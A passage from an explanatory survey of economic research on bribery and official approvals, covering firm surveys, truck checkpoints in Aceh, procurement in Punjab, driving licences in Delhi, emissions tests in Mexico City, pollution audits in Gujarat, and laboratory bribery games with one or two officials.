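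A manager who dislikes the government may exaggerate both the bribes and the wasted time. Kaufmann and Wei therefore built a measure, called "Kvetch", of how much each manager complained about things that everyone in the country shares, such as roads and the mail. Managers who complained more tended to report more red tape, but adjusting for this barely changed the link between bribery and lost time. The adjustment would miss a manager who is content with the roads and angry only at officials. The surveys asked how common bribes were, so treating the answers as a record of what each firm paid is an assumption.

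An individual firm may still save time by paying, as in Kaufmann and Wei's model. Jakob Svensson's *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (2003) used a 1998 survey in Uganda that asked firms for amounts of money instead of ratings. To avoid making anyone confess, the interviewers asked what a similar firm typically paid in a year. Of the 176 firms that answered, about four in five reported bribes. Firms that traded abroad, used public services or paid more kinds of tax were more likely to pay bribes, presumably because they had to deal with more officials.

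Among the firms that paid bribes, more profitable ones paid more, and those that could earn more by moving their capital into another business paid less, as hold-up theory predicts. Svensson's evidence comes from one country and fewer than 200 firms, and a firm may be profitable partly because it bribes. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if bribes are a fixed price for a service.

### Waiting times with and without a request for a bribe

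Management time is an indirect measure of delay. Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers used a more direct one in *Deals and Delays* (2016), the number of days that firms said they had waited for a particular approval. Their data came from the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys in 107 countries. (The surveys now cover 164 economies, the World Bank reported in October 2026.) Each firm also said whether officials had requested or expected an informal payment or gift in connection with that application. Among firms that applied for construction permits, 19% said yes.

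The authors compared firms in the same country, industry and year, and adjusted for size, age, ownership, productivity and the manager's experience:

| Approval | Firms in the comparison | Wait with a bribe request, relative to the wait without one |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 2,763 | 1.53 times |
| Operating licence | 4,696 | 1.56 times |
| Electrical connection | 3,674 | 1.45 times |
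| Customs clearance for imports | 403 | 1.36 times |
| Customs clearance for exports | 393 | 1.15 times |

The difference was about 33 days for a construction permit. The customs figures are less certain because they come from a few hundred firms in the Middle East and North Africa.

Some firms may report both long waits and bribe requests just because they are slow, disorganised or gloomy. To account for this, Freund and colleagues compared several applications by the same firm. If officials wanted a bribe for a firm's electrical connection but not for its building permit, for example, the firm waited about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as usual for the electricity, depending on the method. This comparison is more convincing than the one between firms, because the same manager answered for both applications.

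The theory of speed money makes two further predictions. The first is that firms that can pay a lot should get faster service when an official asks for money, but large firms faced longer delays, if anything. The second is that bribes should help more where the official process is slow, but in countries where a construction permit should take over 200 days, the extra delay for firms facing a bribe request was not clearly smaller. Even among the applications that went through quickly, those with a bribe request took longer than those without.

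Firms in the survey reported whether they were asked for a bribe, not whether they paid, so some of the long waits may belong to firms that refused. But if firms that paid had got much faster service than everyone else, many of the quickest applications should have involved bribe requests, and few did.

A harder problem is that a long wait can cause the request. Suppose that half of all applications take 10 weeks and the other half take 30, for reasons unrelated to bribes, and that each week an applicant has a 2% chance of being asked for money. Applicants who are asked at least once will have waited 24 weeks on average, and the others 18. The ratio is 1.35, although no official has delayed any application. Complicated projects could produce the same pattern, since they take longer and give officials more to object to. The comparison within firms removes differences between firms, but a firm's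 building may still be more complicated than its electrical connection.

Freund and colleagues say they cannot establish the direction of causation. They also point to a puzzle in the idea that officials delay files to attract bribes. A firm that knows how the office works should offer the money on the first day and avoid the wait. If delays persist, presumably some applicants do not know what the official wants, or the official does not know what they will pay.

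### Do bribes help where institutions are weak?

Some studies of whole countries are more favourable to bribery. *Is Corruption an Efficient Grease?* (2010), by Pierre-Guillaume Méon and Laurent Weill, estimated how much output 69 countries got from their capital and labour. More corruption went with lower efficiency where institutions worked well, but the relation was weaker where they worked badly. In some estimates for countries with badly working institutions, the more corrupt ones were more efficient, roughly as Leff and Huntington had expected.

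Five years earlier, Méon and Khalid Sekkat had found the opposite for growth and investment, which corruption harmed more where governments were weak. Both results could be true, because a country can use its factories well and still build few of them. But few countries score badly on corruption and well on other measures of government, or the reverse, so estimates of how these measures interact can easily change with the sample.

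In 2016, Nauro Campos, Ralitza Dimova and Ahmad Saleh reviewed 460 estimates of the effect of corruption on growth from 41 studies. About a third of the estimates showed clear harm, 6% showed a clear benefit, and the rest were too uncertain to show either. The case for beneficial bribery is therefore weak, but the evidence that corruption slows growth is also less solid than people often assume.

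Méon and Weill's result is consistent with the firm surveys. Bribes might help a country by letting firms get around a bad rule, even if officials delay permits to collect bribes. The comparison of waiting times cannot detect this benefit because it covers only firms that applied and does not measure whether the permit served any purpose.

### Why removing a step may not remove a bribe

Countries with more procedures have more corruption, but this does not show that abolishing procedures would reduce corruption. In the tollbooth theory, corruption causes the procedures. Officials who invented one form to make money can invent another when the government abolishes it, unless somebody stops them. If instead a weak government causes both the procedures and the bribes, cutting procedures alone will leave the cause in place.

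The procedure may also exist only on paper. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues warn that changing a rule may have little effect if nobody applies it. They still find that heavy rules leave more room for deals, so simpler rules could help over time. But *Does Greater Regulatory Burden Lead to More Corruption* cites a 2014 study of firms in 25 post-communist countries, in which Dinissa Duvanova attributed bribery to how officials implemented the rules, not to how heavy the rules were.

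How much removing a step reduces bribery also depends on how much discretion the step gives officials. Most of the steps that Djankov and colleagues counted give them little, and a founder who no longer has to publish a newspaper notice saves the fee but probably no bribe. An inspector who can refuse to let the business open has far more power to demand a bribe.

Even when officials do sell an approval, abolishing it may save applicants less than the bribe they paid for it. In the earlier example from Shleifer and Vishny's model, applicants paid three independent officials $750 in total. If the government abolishes one approval, the other two officials raise their price from $250 to $333 each. Applicants then pay $667, so they save $83 instead of $250. The number who go ahead rises from 250 to 333, but total bribes also rise, from $187,500 to about $222,000.

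## Field studies of checkpoints and purchasing offices

Under the 2005 peace agreement that ended a 30-year civil war in the Indonesian province of Aceh, 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police there left between September 2005 and January 2006. Many of them had staffed roadside checkpoints where truck drivers paid to get through, so the withdrawal removed many approvers at once for reasons unrelated to bribes. A driver has to pass every checkpoint to deliver the cargo, so the checkpoints are complementary approvals.

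Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, sent local surveyors along on 304 truck trips between November 2005 and July 2006. The surveyors recorded the time, place and amount of more than 6,000 illegal payments. The officers apparently did not notice them, because most drivers travel with an assistant. In 12 interviews, drivers reported on average more than twice what surveyors had recorded on trips at about the same time. Drivers get a fixed sum for the road and keep what they don't spend, so they have a reason to exaggerate. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the amounts that firms report in surveys.

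An average trip cost $325. About $40 of that, or 13%, went to illegal payments, more than the driver and assistant together earned. Officers at checkpoints received about $14, and soldiers and police who escorted convoys received another $14. Most of the rest went to staff at weigh stations.

At a checkpoint, the driver usually handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Surveyors saw 5,387 payments, and the officer mentioned a specific violation in only 21 cases, so almost all were extortive bribes. Drivers who refused risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would mean several days in court.

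Weigh station attendants took both kinds of bribe. Of the trucks in the survey, 84% were more than 5% over the weight limit. The attendants should have ticketed nearly all of these and made them unload, but they ticketed only 3% and took bribes from the rest. Two thirds of the drivers whose trucks were not overweight also paid. Drivers paid about 36 cents more for each extra ton, which gave them a slight reason to load less. But a truck that weighs twice as much does 16 times the damage to the road, by the standard engineering estimate, so the bribes probably discouraged overloading far too little.

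### Prices at the remaining checkpoints

The two main roads out of Aceh both end in Medan, in the province of North Sumatra, where no troops withdrew. On the road from Meulaboh, the average number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 in the first two months of the survey to 2.5 in the last two, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12. Olken and Barron therefore looked at whether officers in North Sumatra charged more once drivers were paying fewer people in Aceh.

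They did charge more. Olken and Barron measured the response as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the average payment at a checkpoint when the number of checkpoints on the route rises by 1%. The possible values have different meanings:

- At 0, officers charge the same however many other checkpoints there are.
- At −1, the remaining officers make up everything that the departed ones used to collect, as they would if one boss set the total for the whole road.
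- Between 0 and −1, the remaining officers make up only part of it, as Shleifer and Vishny's model implies for officials who set their bribes independently.

Estimates of the elasticity of the payment per checkpoint with respect to the number of checkpoints ranged from about −0.55 to −0.79, depending on the method. On the Meulaboh road, the number of checkpoints fell by about 65%, from roughly 43 to 15. With an elasticity of −0.55, each remaining officer would charge about 1.8 times as much as before, and a driver's total payments at checkpoints would fall by 37%.

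Olken and Barron also give a larger example. In interviews in March 2005, before their survey began, drivers reported stopping at an average of 90 checkpoints. After the withdrawal, the average was 18. By the same calculation, this 80% cut in checkpoints reduced payments by only 51%. The figure of 90 is uncertain because drivers often could not remember how many checkpoints they had passed.

The fall is larger than the simplest version of the model predicts. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, going from 43 independent officials to 15 lowers the total price only from $977 to $938, because the price is already close to the most that anyone would pay. Officers in Aceh seem to have charged much less than drivers could have paid. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have held back because asking for too much risked a political backlash that would close all the checkpoints.

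Most of the estimates were also too imprecise to rule out −1, so a single boss could have been setting the prices. Olken and Barron therefore also compared costs across the ten districts on each trip, which troops left at different times. If a district commander set the total for the district, closing a checkpoint there would not change the cost of crossing it. If officers ignored how many other checkpoints there were, the cost would fall in proportion to the number of checkpoints. In the main estimates, a district with 10% fewer checkpoints cost about 6% to 7% less to cross, which suggests that officers set their own prices but took account of the other checkpoints. A further check using troop numbers gave higher and less precise estimates, some of which could not rule out a proportional fall.

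The tsunami of December 2004 had wrecked much of the coast, and a fast recovery around Meulaboh might have raised what shippers would pay to use that road. The district comparison also helps with this problem, because any such change would affect a whole trip and so cannot easily explain differences between districts on the same trip.

### Higher payments near the destination

The second test concerned hold-up. A delivery worth $100 on arrival might have to pass two checkpoints, where each officer can get 10% of what the driver stands to lose. The officer at the last checkpoint gets $10. At the first checkpoint, the driver expects to pay that $10 later, so only $90 is at stake and the officer gets $9. With more checkpoints, the first officer gets even less.

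Trucks travelled in both directions, so the same checkpoint came early on some trips and late on others. Olken and Barron could therefore compare what the same officers collected early and late in a trip. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by 16% from the start of a trip to the end. The road from Banda Aceh showed no clear pattern. It passes through other cities, so officers may not have known which trucks were going all the way to Medan. This explanation is plausible, but the predicted rise still appeared on only one of the two roads.

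The rise was small even on the Meulaboh road. Olken and Barron calculate from it that an officer could get only about 0.5% of what the driver had at stake. They call this a puzzle, since officers could beat drivers or hold up their trucks.

There is better evidence that officers and drivers bargained at all. At the same checkpoint in the same month, drivers paid about 17% more when an officer visibly carried a gun, and about 5% more for each additional officer. A gun at the next checkpoint didn't affect the payment, so the higher payments don't just reflect more dangerous stretches of road. Drivers with more valuable cargo also paid more, much as profitable firms did in Svensson's survey in Uganda.

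### When officials coordinate

Officials at one weigh station had a more elaborate scheme. Before leaving Medan, a driver could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16 and then pay a flat $5.50 at the weigh station, however overloaded the truck was. Drivers without a coupon paid more for each extra ton. The coupon therefore saved the most money for the most overloaded trucks, which did the most damage to the roads.

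Truck drivers travelling between Jakarta and Bandung, on the island of Java, mostly made monthly payments to police officials and criminal organisations connected to them, and paid little at checkpoints. Olken and Barron suggest that officials there may have centralised collection to avoid charging too much in total. If so, arresting the people at the top could raise bribes, because the officers below would start setting their own prices.

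Coordination can also make things worse for the people who pay. In *The Real State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2024) studied the traffic police in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The agency took in five times as much as it collected in fines. Station managers gave each team of officers a daily quota of drivers to bring in, and then took bribes from those drivers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. On randomly chosen days, managers cut these quotas by at least half in return for compensation. The researchers concluded that the quotas caused 65% of the traffic jams at the intersections and almost all of the accidents. Higher quotas also led officers to make more false accusations. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a boss limits what officials charge a given group of applicants, but these managers used officers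 to bring in more people who would have to pay.

In Aceh, the surveyors could ride only with firms that agreed to take them, and they left out empty trucks and trucks carrying tsunami aid. They observed only trips that took place. The study therefore cannot show how much trade the payments prevented, or whether the checkpoints made the roads safer during the war.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

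Officials who check public spending are supposed to prevent waste, so reducing their power could cost the public money. Bandiera, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, tested this with a randomised trial in Punjab, Pakistan. The trial involved officers who buy supplies such as paper and pens for government offices. The local branch of the Accountant General's office, a federal agency, had to approve these officers' payments.

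An earlier report on the project, *Motivating bureaucrats* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2017), describes how this worked. An office could submit a bill only after it had received the goods. The accountants could then reject the bill if they found fault with the paperwork, often without giving a reason, and bills could wait for weeks. This was a form of hold-up, because the seller had already delivered the goods and could do little about it. Sellers who expected this charged more, and some would not sell to the government.

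Bandiera and colleagues call this a "market for approvals". The accountants had a monopoly on approving bills, but clerks in the purchasing offices also guarded their knowledge of which papers would get a bill approved. The accountants were far from the only problem. When the researchers asked purchasing officers why they got poor value for money, unclear requirements and the need for connections or speed money accounted for 13 points out of 100, and late budgets for 25.

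J-PAL's *The Effect of Increased Autonomy vs. Performance Pay on Procurement Officers’ Performance* describes how the researchers divided 600 officers at random into four groups:

- Officers with more autonomy got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to pay sellers directly, and a list of the documents that the accountants could lawfully demand.
- Officers with performance pay could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary if they paid low prices for goods of a given quality.
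- A third group got both.
- A fourth group got neither.

Officers in all four groups entered their purchases in an online system, with details such as the brand and weight of printer paper, so the researchers could compare what different offices paid for nearly identical goods. For pens worth 25 rupees, officers paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020).

The results depended on how quickly the accountants worked. The researchers classed an accounts office as slow if it left more than 40% of its approvals to the end of the financial year:

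| Change in prices paid | All offices | Slow accountants | Prompt accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | 8–9% lower | up to 15% lower | no effect |
| Performance pay | no clear effect | no effect | 6% lower |

Officers with more autonomy did not buy more or choose worse goods. Where accountants were slow, an officer with cash could buy from sellers who would not have waited for a government cheque. Very long delays also became 15% less likely, mainly in offices with slow accountants. Where accountants were prompt, sellers already expected their money on time, so the cash made little difference. Performance pay made more difference where accountants were prompt, probably because sellers who expect to wait months for payment won't lower their prices, even for an officer who wants a better deal.

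When officers first submitted bills under the new cash arrangement, many accounts offices refused to approve them, and many officers reported that the accountants asked for "compensation". Officers had to submit a bill three times on average before it was approved. The finance department eventually had the Chief Inspector of Treasury order the accountants to speed up.

### What the Punjab trial leaves open

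The experiment randomly assigned more autonomy to some officers, but it did not randomly assign the accountants they dealt with. Districts with slow accountants may also have had fewer sellers or later budgets, and late budgets alone could push approvals towards the end of the year. The average effect of autonomy is therefore more certain than the reason it varied.

The project's assignment was not perfectly random either. Some offices turned out to have several accounts that the draw had put in different groups, so Bandiera and colleagues moved accounts to put each office in a single group. Many ended up in the group that got both autonomy and performance pay. The groups still looked similar in their mix of districts and departments.

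Prices also cannot show whether the accountants delayed bills to get bribes or because they were lazy, and VoxDev notes that the researchers take no position on this. Officers got the cash and the list of documents together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

More importantly, the officers with more autonomy were still supervised. They had to record every purchase, researchers checked some of the goods in person, and accountants reviewed the bills before refilling the cash. We can therefore learn little from the trial about officers who can spend money without anybody looking at the prices. The trial was also too short to show whether jobs with more autonomy would attract dishonest people.

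An approval meant to stop waste can cost more than the waste it stops, depending on the officers and the approvers. For example, an office's supplies might cost $100,000 if its officers were honest and sellers were paid at once. If slow accountants prevent all theft but raise prices by 15%, the office pays $115,000. Without the check, it would pay $105,000 if the officers stole 5% and $130,000 if they stole 30%, so ending the check would save money only in the first case. Prompt accountants who add only 1% to prices would be worth keeping in both cases.

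On average, Punjab seems to have been closer to the case with mostly honest officers and slow accountants. VoxDev recommends more autonomy there, and rigorous audits after the purchase. An auditor who arrives after the seller has been paid cannot hold up the payment but can still threaten the officer with a bad report. But if accountants take a share of the stolen money instead of stopping the theft, the public pays for both the theft and the delay. If officers steal 30%, that comes to $145,000.

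## Field studies of approvals bought by the unqualified

Most truck drivers in Aceh paid for passage they were entitled to, but weigh station staff also took bribes to let overloaded trucks through. The damage from such collusive bribes depends on what an honest check would have stopped. Researchers have tried to measure this damage for driving tests in Delhi, car emissions tests in Mexico City and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

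### Driving licences in Delhi

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007), in *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, studied men who were applying for a car licence. The working-paper version, *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006), describes how the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, followed 822 applicants in 2004 and 2005. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

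- The bonus group could earn 2,000 rupees (about $43) by getting the licence within 31 days of the learner's permit, one day more than the legal minimum.
- The lesson group got up to 15 free driving lessons of half an hour each.
- The comparison group got neither.

Men who returned with a licence took a surprise driving test. The tester first asked them to tell the brake from the accelerator, find the clutch and describe the gears. Those who couldn't do this failed at once, and the table counts them as unable to drive.

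| Group | Got a licence | Hired an agent (of those licensed) | Could not drive (of those licensed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 39% | 78% | 61% |
| Bonus | 65% | 78% | 69% |
| Free lessons | 48% | 59% | 11% |

For every 100 men, the bonus group obtained 26 more licences than the comparison group, and about 21 of those went to men who could not drive. Some of the extra licences arose because more men in the bonus group applied. Among those who applied, wanting the licence quickly helped much more than learning to drive. The success rate was 59% in the comparison group, 17 points higher in the bonus group, and only 5 points higher in the lesson group, whose difference from the comparison group could be due to chance.

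The researchers lost touch with 13% of the comparison group and 15% of the lesson group, but only 4% of the bonus group. Even if 65% of the missing men in the first two groups had got licences, both groups would still have had a lower licence rate than the bonus group.

Only seven of the licensed men reported bribing an official directly. Most hired an agent, a private go-between who dealt with the licensing office for them. In the comparison group, men without an agent spent about 560 rupees, and 94% of them took the official driving test. Men with an agent spent about 720 rupees more, and only 12% took it.

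Bertrand and colleagues did not see agents pay officials. But an agent saved the applicant about two hours, worth some 80 rupees at the study's average wage, so applicants were evidently paying for more than a shorter wait. The bonus group spent about the same as the comparison group, although in Lui's queue model people in a hurry pay more.

### Good drivers who failed

An honest applicant could still take the test at the office, but about a third of the men who tried this did not get the licence on the first attempt and had to retake the test or hire an agent. How well they drove made little difference to whether they succeeded. The first-attempt success rate was 65% in the comparison group, 67% in the bonus group and 68% in the lesson group, although the men who took the official test in the lesson group were much better drivers. Across all three groups, 74% of the men who later failed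 the surprise test had succeeded at their first official test, compared with 65% of those who passed the surprise test.

Bertrand and colleagues conclude that examiners failed people arbitrarily to push them towards agents. Laziness is a less likely explanation, because the examiner was in the car and could easily see who could drive. But these success rates cover only men who eventually got a licence, so if bad drivers who failed were more likely to give up, the official test was somewhat less arbitrary than it looks. Such dropouts probably don't change the result much, since only 71 men got a learner's permit but never a full licence, compared with more than 400 who got both.

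### Which rules an agent could get round

After the main study, the researchers sent six actors to 224 agents. Each actor followed one of six scripts. An actor who could drive and had all his papers got a price of 1,278 rupees after bargaining. The other five scripts each added a problem:

| The actor's problem | Agents who said they could get the licence | Average price, in rupees |
|---|---|---|
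| Could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% | 1,341 |
| Had no proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| Had no proof of address | 50% | 2,563 |
| Needed the licence in under 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| Could not come back to the office | 5% | 1,595 |

The last two prices come from only two or three agents each, but the general pattern is clear enough to show that agents charged almost nothing extra when the applicant could not drive, the one problem that makes a driver dangerous. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials bent the rules their superiors could not easily check. A superior can look in the file for a proof of address or compare two dates, but cannot tell from the file whether the applicant can drive.

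These prices gave applicants little reason to learn. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that driving lessons cost about 1,800 rupees, including the value of the time. Knowing how to drive saved a man only about 60 rupees if he still used an agent. It saved him about 720 if he went without one, but he then had a one-in-three chance of failing the first test. He might still have learned for his own safety, but he did not have to learn to get a license. The study did not track the men's driving afterward, so it does not estimate how many accidents resulted.

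### Emissions tests in Mexico City

The machines at Mexico City's emissions test centres measured a car's exhaust directly, so technicians could not type in a false reading, but they did type in which car was being tested. For a bribe, a technician could test a clean "donor car" and record the result under a dirty car's plate number. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015) looked for traces of donor cars in the test records.

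*Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012), a draft of the article, explains the method. Suppose an old van and a nearly new hatchback are tested in the same lane a few minutes apart, and their readings for four gases are almost identical. This could happen once by chance, but a centre where it happens often is probably using donor cars.

1. For each centre, Oliva predicted the readings from each car's age, make, engine and mileage, as well as the time and the lane.
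2. She then tested whether the readings of the car just before it in the same lane improved the prediction. At an honest centre they should not.
3. Similar cars might arrive together, for example from one company's fleet, so she also adjusted for readings taken at about the same time in neighbouring lanes.

At 63 of the 80 centres, the link between one car and the next was too strong to be plausibly due to chance. If all 80 had been honest, the statistical test would have wrongly flagged about four. A second method, which compared the real order of the car tests with thousands of shuffled orders, flagged 75 centres.

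This shows which centres cheated, but not how many customers did. For that, Oliva used the centres with the least sign of cheating to estimate how often a given kind of car passes honestly, and then looked for extra passes elsewhere. A rough version of the calculation uses only two numbers. Cars passed 75.9% of the time at the cleanest centres and 78.6% of the time overall. If a share x of owners cheat and always pass, then

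0.786 = x + (1 − x) × 0.759,

which makes x about 11%. Oliva's full model also takes account of owners' decisions to retest or to skip the test. It gives 9.6% of owners, each paying a bribe of about $20 on top of the $16 test fee. The figure is for older cars, which could not earn an exemption from the city's weekly no-driving day. It is probably a little low, because owners of dirty cars may have avoided the honest centres.

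The bribe is close to what newspaper reporters paid in 2002, when they took a dirty car to seven centres and six sold them a pass for $5 to $40. With 80 centres to choose from, a car owner could refuse any that asked for much more. Oliva's model assumes this competition instead of testing it, but a low price is what one would expect when approvers compete to sell undeserved approvals.

Bribery did less harm to the air than one would expect from the number of dishonest centres, because a dirty car had a good chance of eventually passing an honest test. In the draft's simulation, if bribes became too expensive for anyone to pay, only 0.4% of owners would repair their cars. Most of the others would retake the test, because every second retest was free and a car's readings vary from one test to the next. The published article estimates that ending the cheating and also making retests more expensive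 would cut emissions by 3,708 tons, at a high cost to car owners.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. An auditor visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so it can get a favorable report by hiring an auditor known for giving them, without bribing anyone.

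Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
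- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been close to the colleges'.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. According to a shorter report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

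The colleges also measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. A reading just under the limit satisfies the law and is less suspicious than a very low one.

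Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

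The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to being cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a truthful report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants as punishment.

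The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. An auditor who hopes the plant will hire him again has a reason to be lenient even if someone repeats them. The experiment lasted only two years, and plants might in time have learned to bribe auditors they had not chosen.

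The same project doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results the estimated drop in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

The pollution board later adopted random assignment, fees set in advance and repeat measurements in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, had helped fund the experiment.)

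### Who pays the checker, and who checks the result

The amount of money paid was a poor guide to the harm. Delhi applicants paid about $15 extra and Mexico City drivers about $20, while Gujarat's factories paid less than an honest audit would have cost them. Adding up only the bribes would miss the pollution in Gujarat. The harm came from unsafe drivers, dirty cars and dirty factories that a working check might have stopped.

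In Mexico City and Gujarat, the people under inspection chose and paid their inspectors, and an inspector who failed them could lose the next job. Gujarat's results are good evidence that changing this arrangement, together with repeat measurements, can make inspectors more honest. Delhi's driving examiners were not honest even though they already worked for the state and each applicant had to use the office for his own district. Apart from the researchers, who gave a surprise test, no one retested a sample of new drivers. This suggests that the repeat measurements mattered a good deal in Gujarat, although comparing two such different systems cannot prove it. Machine-scored driving tests address the same weakness by creating a record that a superior can check.

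### Cheap and frequent approvals

All three studies concern small decisions that inspectors make repeatedly. Delhi issued about 314,000 licences in a year, and Mexico City's records covered 1.6 million cars. Repetition makes bribery easy to organise, because agents know the price and technicians know the routine, but it also makes cheating easier to catch. If an auditor in Gujarat faked all three visits to a plant, there was a 49% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. If the auditor did the same at five plants, the chance rose to 96%.

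Someone who decides on a single mining permit takes the risk only once. If the chance of getting caught is 20% and the loss would be $400,000, the lowest bribe worth taking is $80,000. No learner driver would pay that, but a company that expects to earn $10 million from the mine easily could, and might have enough left to bribe whoever reviews the decision. But rival companies and journalists watch a mining permit more closely than a driving test, which may raise the chance of getting caught. A statistical test like Oliva's couldn't detect the bribe, because it needs many similar decisions to compare.

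## Laboratory and simulation experiments with second and rival approvers

Gujarat's pollution board let researchers change who chose and paid its auditors, but few governments would let researchers vary how many officials must approve a permit or how many rival offices can issue one. Economists have therefore varied both in laboratory experiments with students, and two researchers in India have run a related test with language models in place of officials.

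### The bribery game

Most of these experiments build on a game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2002), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, designed for two players, a firm and an official. The instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The firm may offer the official up to 9 points. Making an offer costs the firm 2 points, even if the official turns it down.
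2. If the official accepts, the experimenters triple the bribe, on the assumption that money means more to an official than to a firm.
3. The official then makes an honest decision, which gives each player 36 points, or a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30.
4. A corrupt decision also takes 3 points from each of the 16 other people in the session.

With a bribe of 6 and a corrupt decision, the firm and the official each end up with 48 points, 12 more than if they had played honestly. The other 16 people lose 48 points in total, twice what the pair gains.

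The firm cannot enforce the deal. An official who takes the 6 points and then decides honestly gets 54 points instead of 48. In theory, playing many rounds together does not solve this. A selfish official would cheat in the last round, so the firm would offer nothing then. The official therefore has no reason to keep the deal in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

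The 1999 version of *An Experimental Bribery Game* reports that 18 pairs of students in Bonn played 30 rounds of each variant of the game. Officials made the corrupt decision in 65% of rounds, both in the variant where it harmed others and in the one where it didn't. In a third variant, every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out. Corrupt decisions then fell to 44% of rounds, and the average offer fell from 4.5 points to 2.9.

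A pair that bribed in all 30 rounds ran an 8.6% risk of losing everything. Since bribery could raise their earnings by a third or more, players who cared only about their average earnings would have accepted that risk. Many did not, although most of them underestimated how a small risk adds up over many rounds. If real officials are as cautious, the lowest bribe they will take is higher than the expected loss, p × L. But the pairs differed a lot under this risk, with some officials never making a corrupt decision and one doing so in 93% of rounds.

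### Two officials who must agree

If an official goes along with a corrupt deal a quarter of the time, two officials who decide independently should both go along only about 6% of the time. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 people in Munich. The four-eyes principle requires two people to approve a decision. A corrupt decision gave the briber 16 points and took 4 from the official and 24 from the public. The players stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody could get caught.

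Some bribers faced one official and others faced two. When two officials disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, one objection was enough to block the deal.

| Who decided | Average bribe offered | Possible corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 points | 25% |
| Two officials, each getting the full bribe | 3.6 points | 47% |
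| Two officials sharing the bribe | 4.2 points | 42% |

Adding a second official made corrupt deals more common, even with a veto. Pairs were most likely to cooperate when the bribe was large. Schickora read their messages and found that arguments about profit crowded out arguments for sparing the public. Pairs also seemed better than lone officials at seeing that keeping the deal would bring more bribes in later rounds.

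A second approver should make bribery more expensive, unless sharing the blame makes each official feel much less guilty. Suppose an official wants $4,000 for the risk of punishment and $6,000 for a bad conscience. Two such officials would cost the briber $20,000. But if sharing the blame reduces the amount each wants for a bad conscience to $1,000, the two together cost $10,000, the same as one official acting alone.

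In Munich, bribers offered about 30% more to two officials who had to share than to a single one. Schickora suggests that the extra money compensated two people who each felt fully responsible, which would mean that sharing did not reduce their guilt. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) suggests the opposite, because participants were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people, than in embezzlement, which needs only one, even though the outcomes were equivalent.

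Whether officials can talk to each other may matter more than guilt. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of officials who could chat before deciding with pairs who could not. Without a chat, each official accepted 50% of bribes, and both officials in a pair accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With a chat, each accepted 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases. The chat mainly led the two officials to make the same choice, which they did in 79% of cases instead of 50%, and a second official who always agrees with the first stops no bribes.

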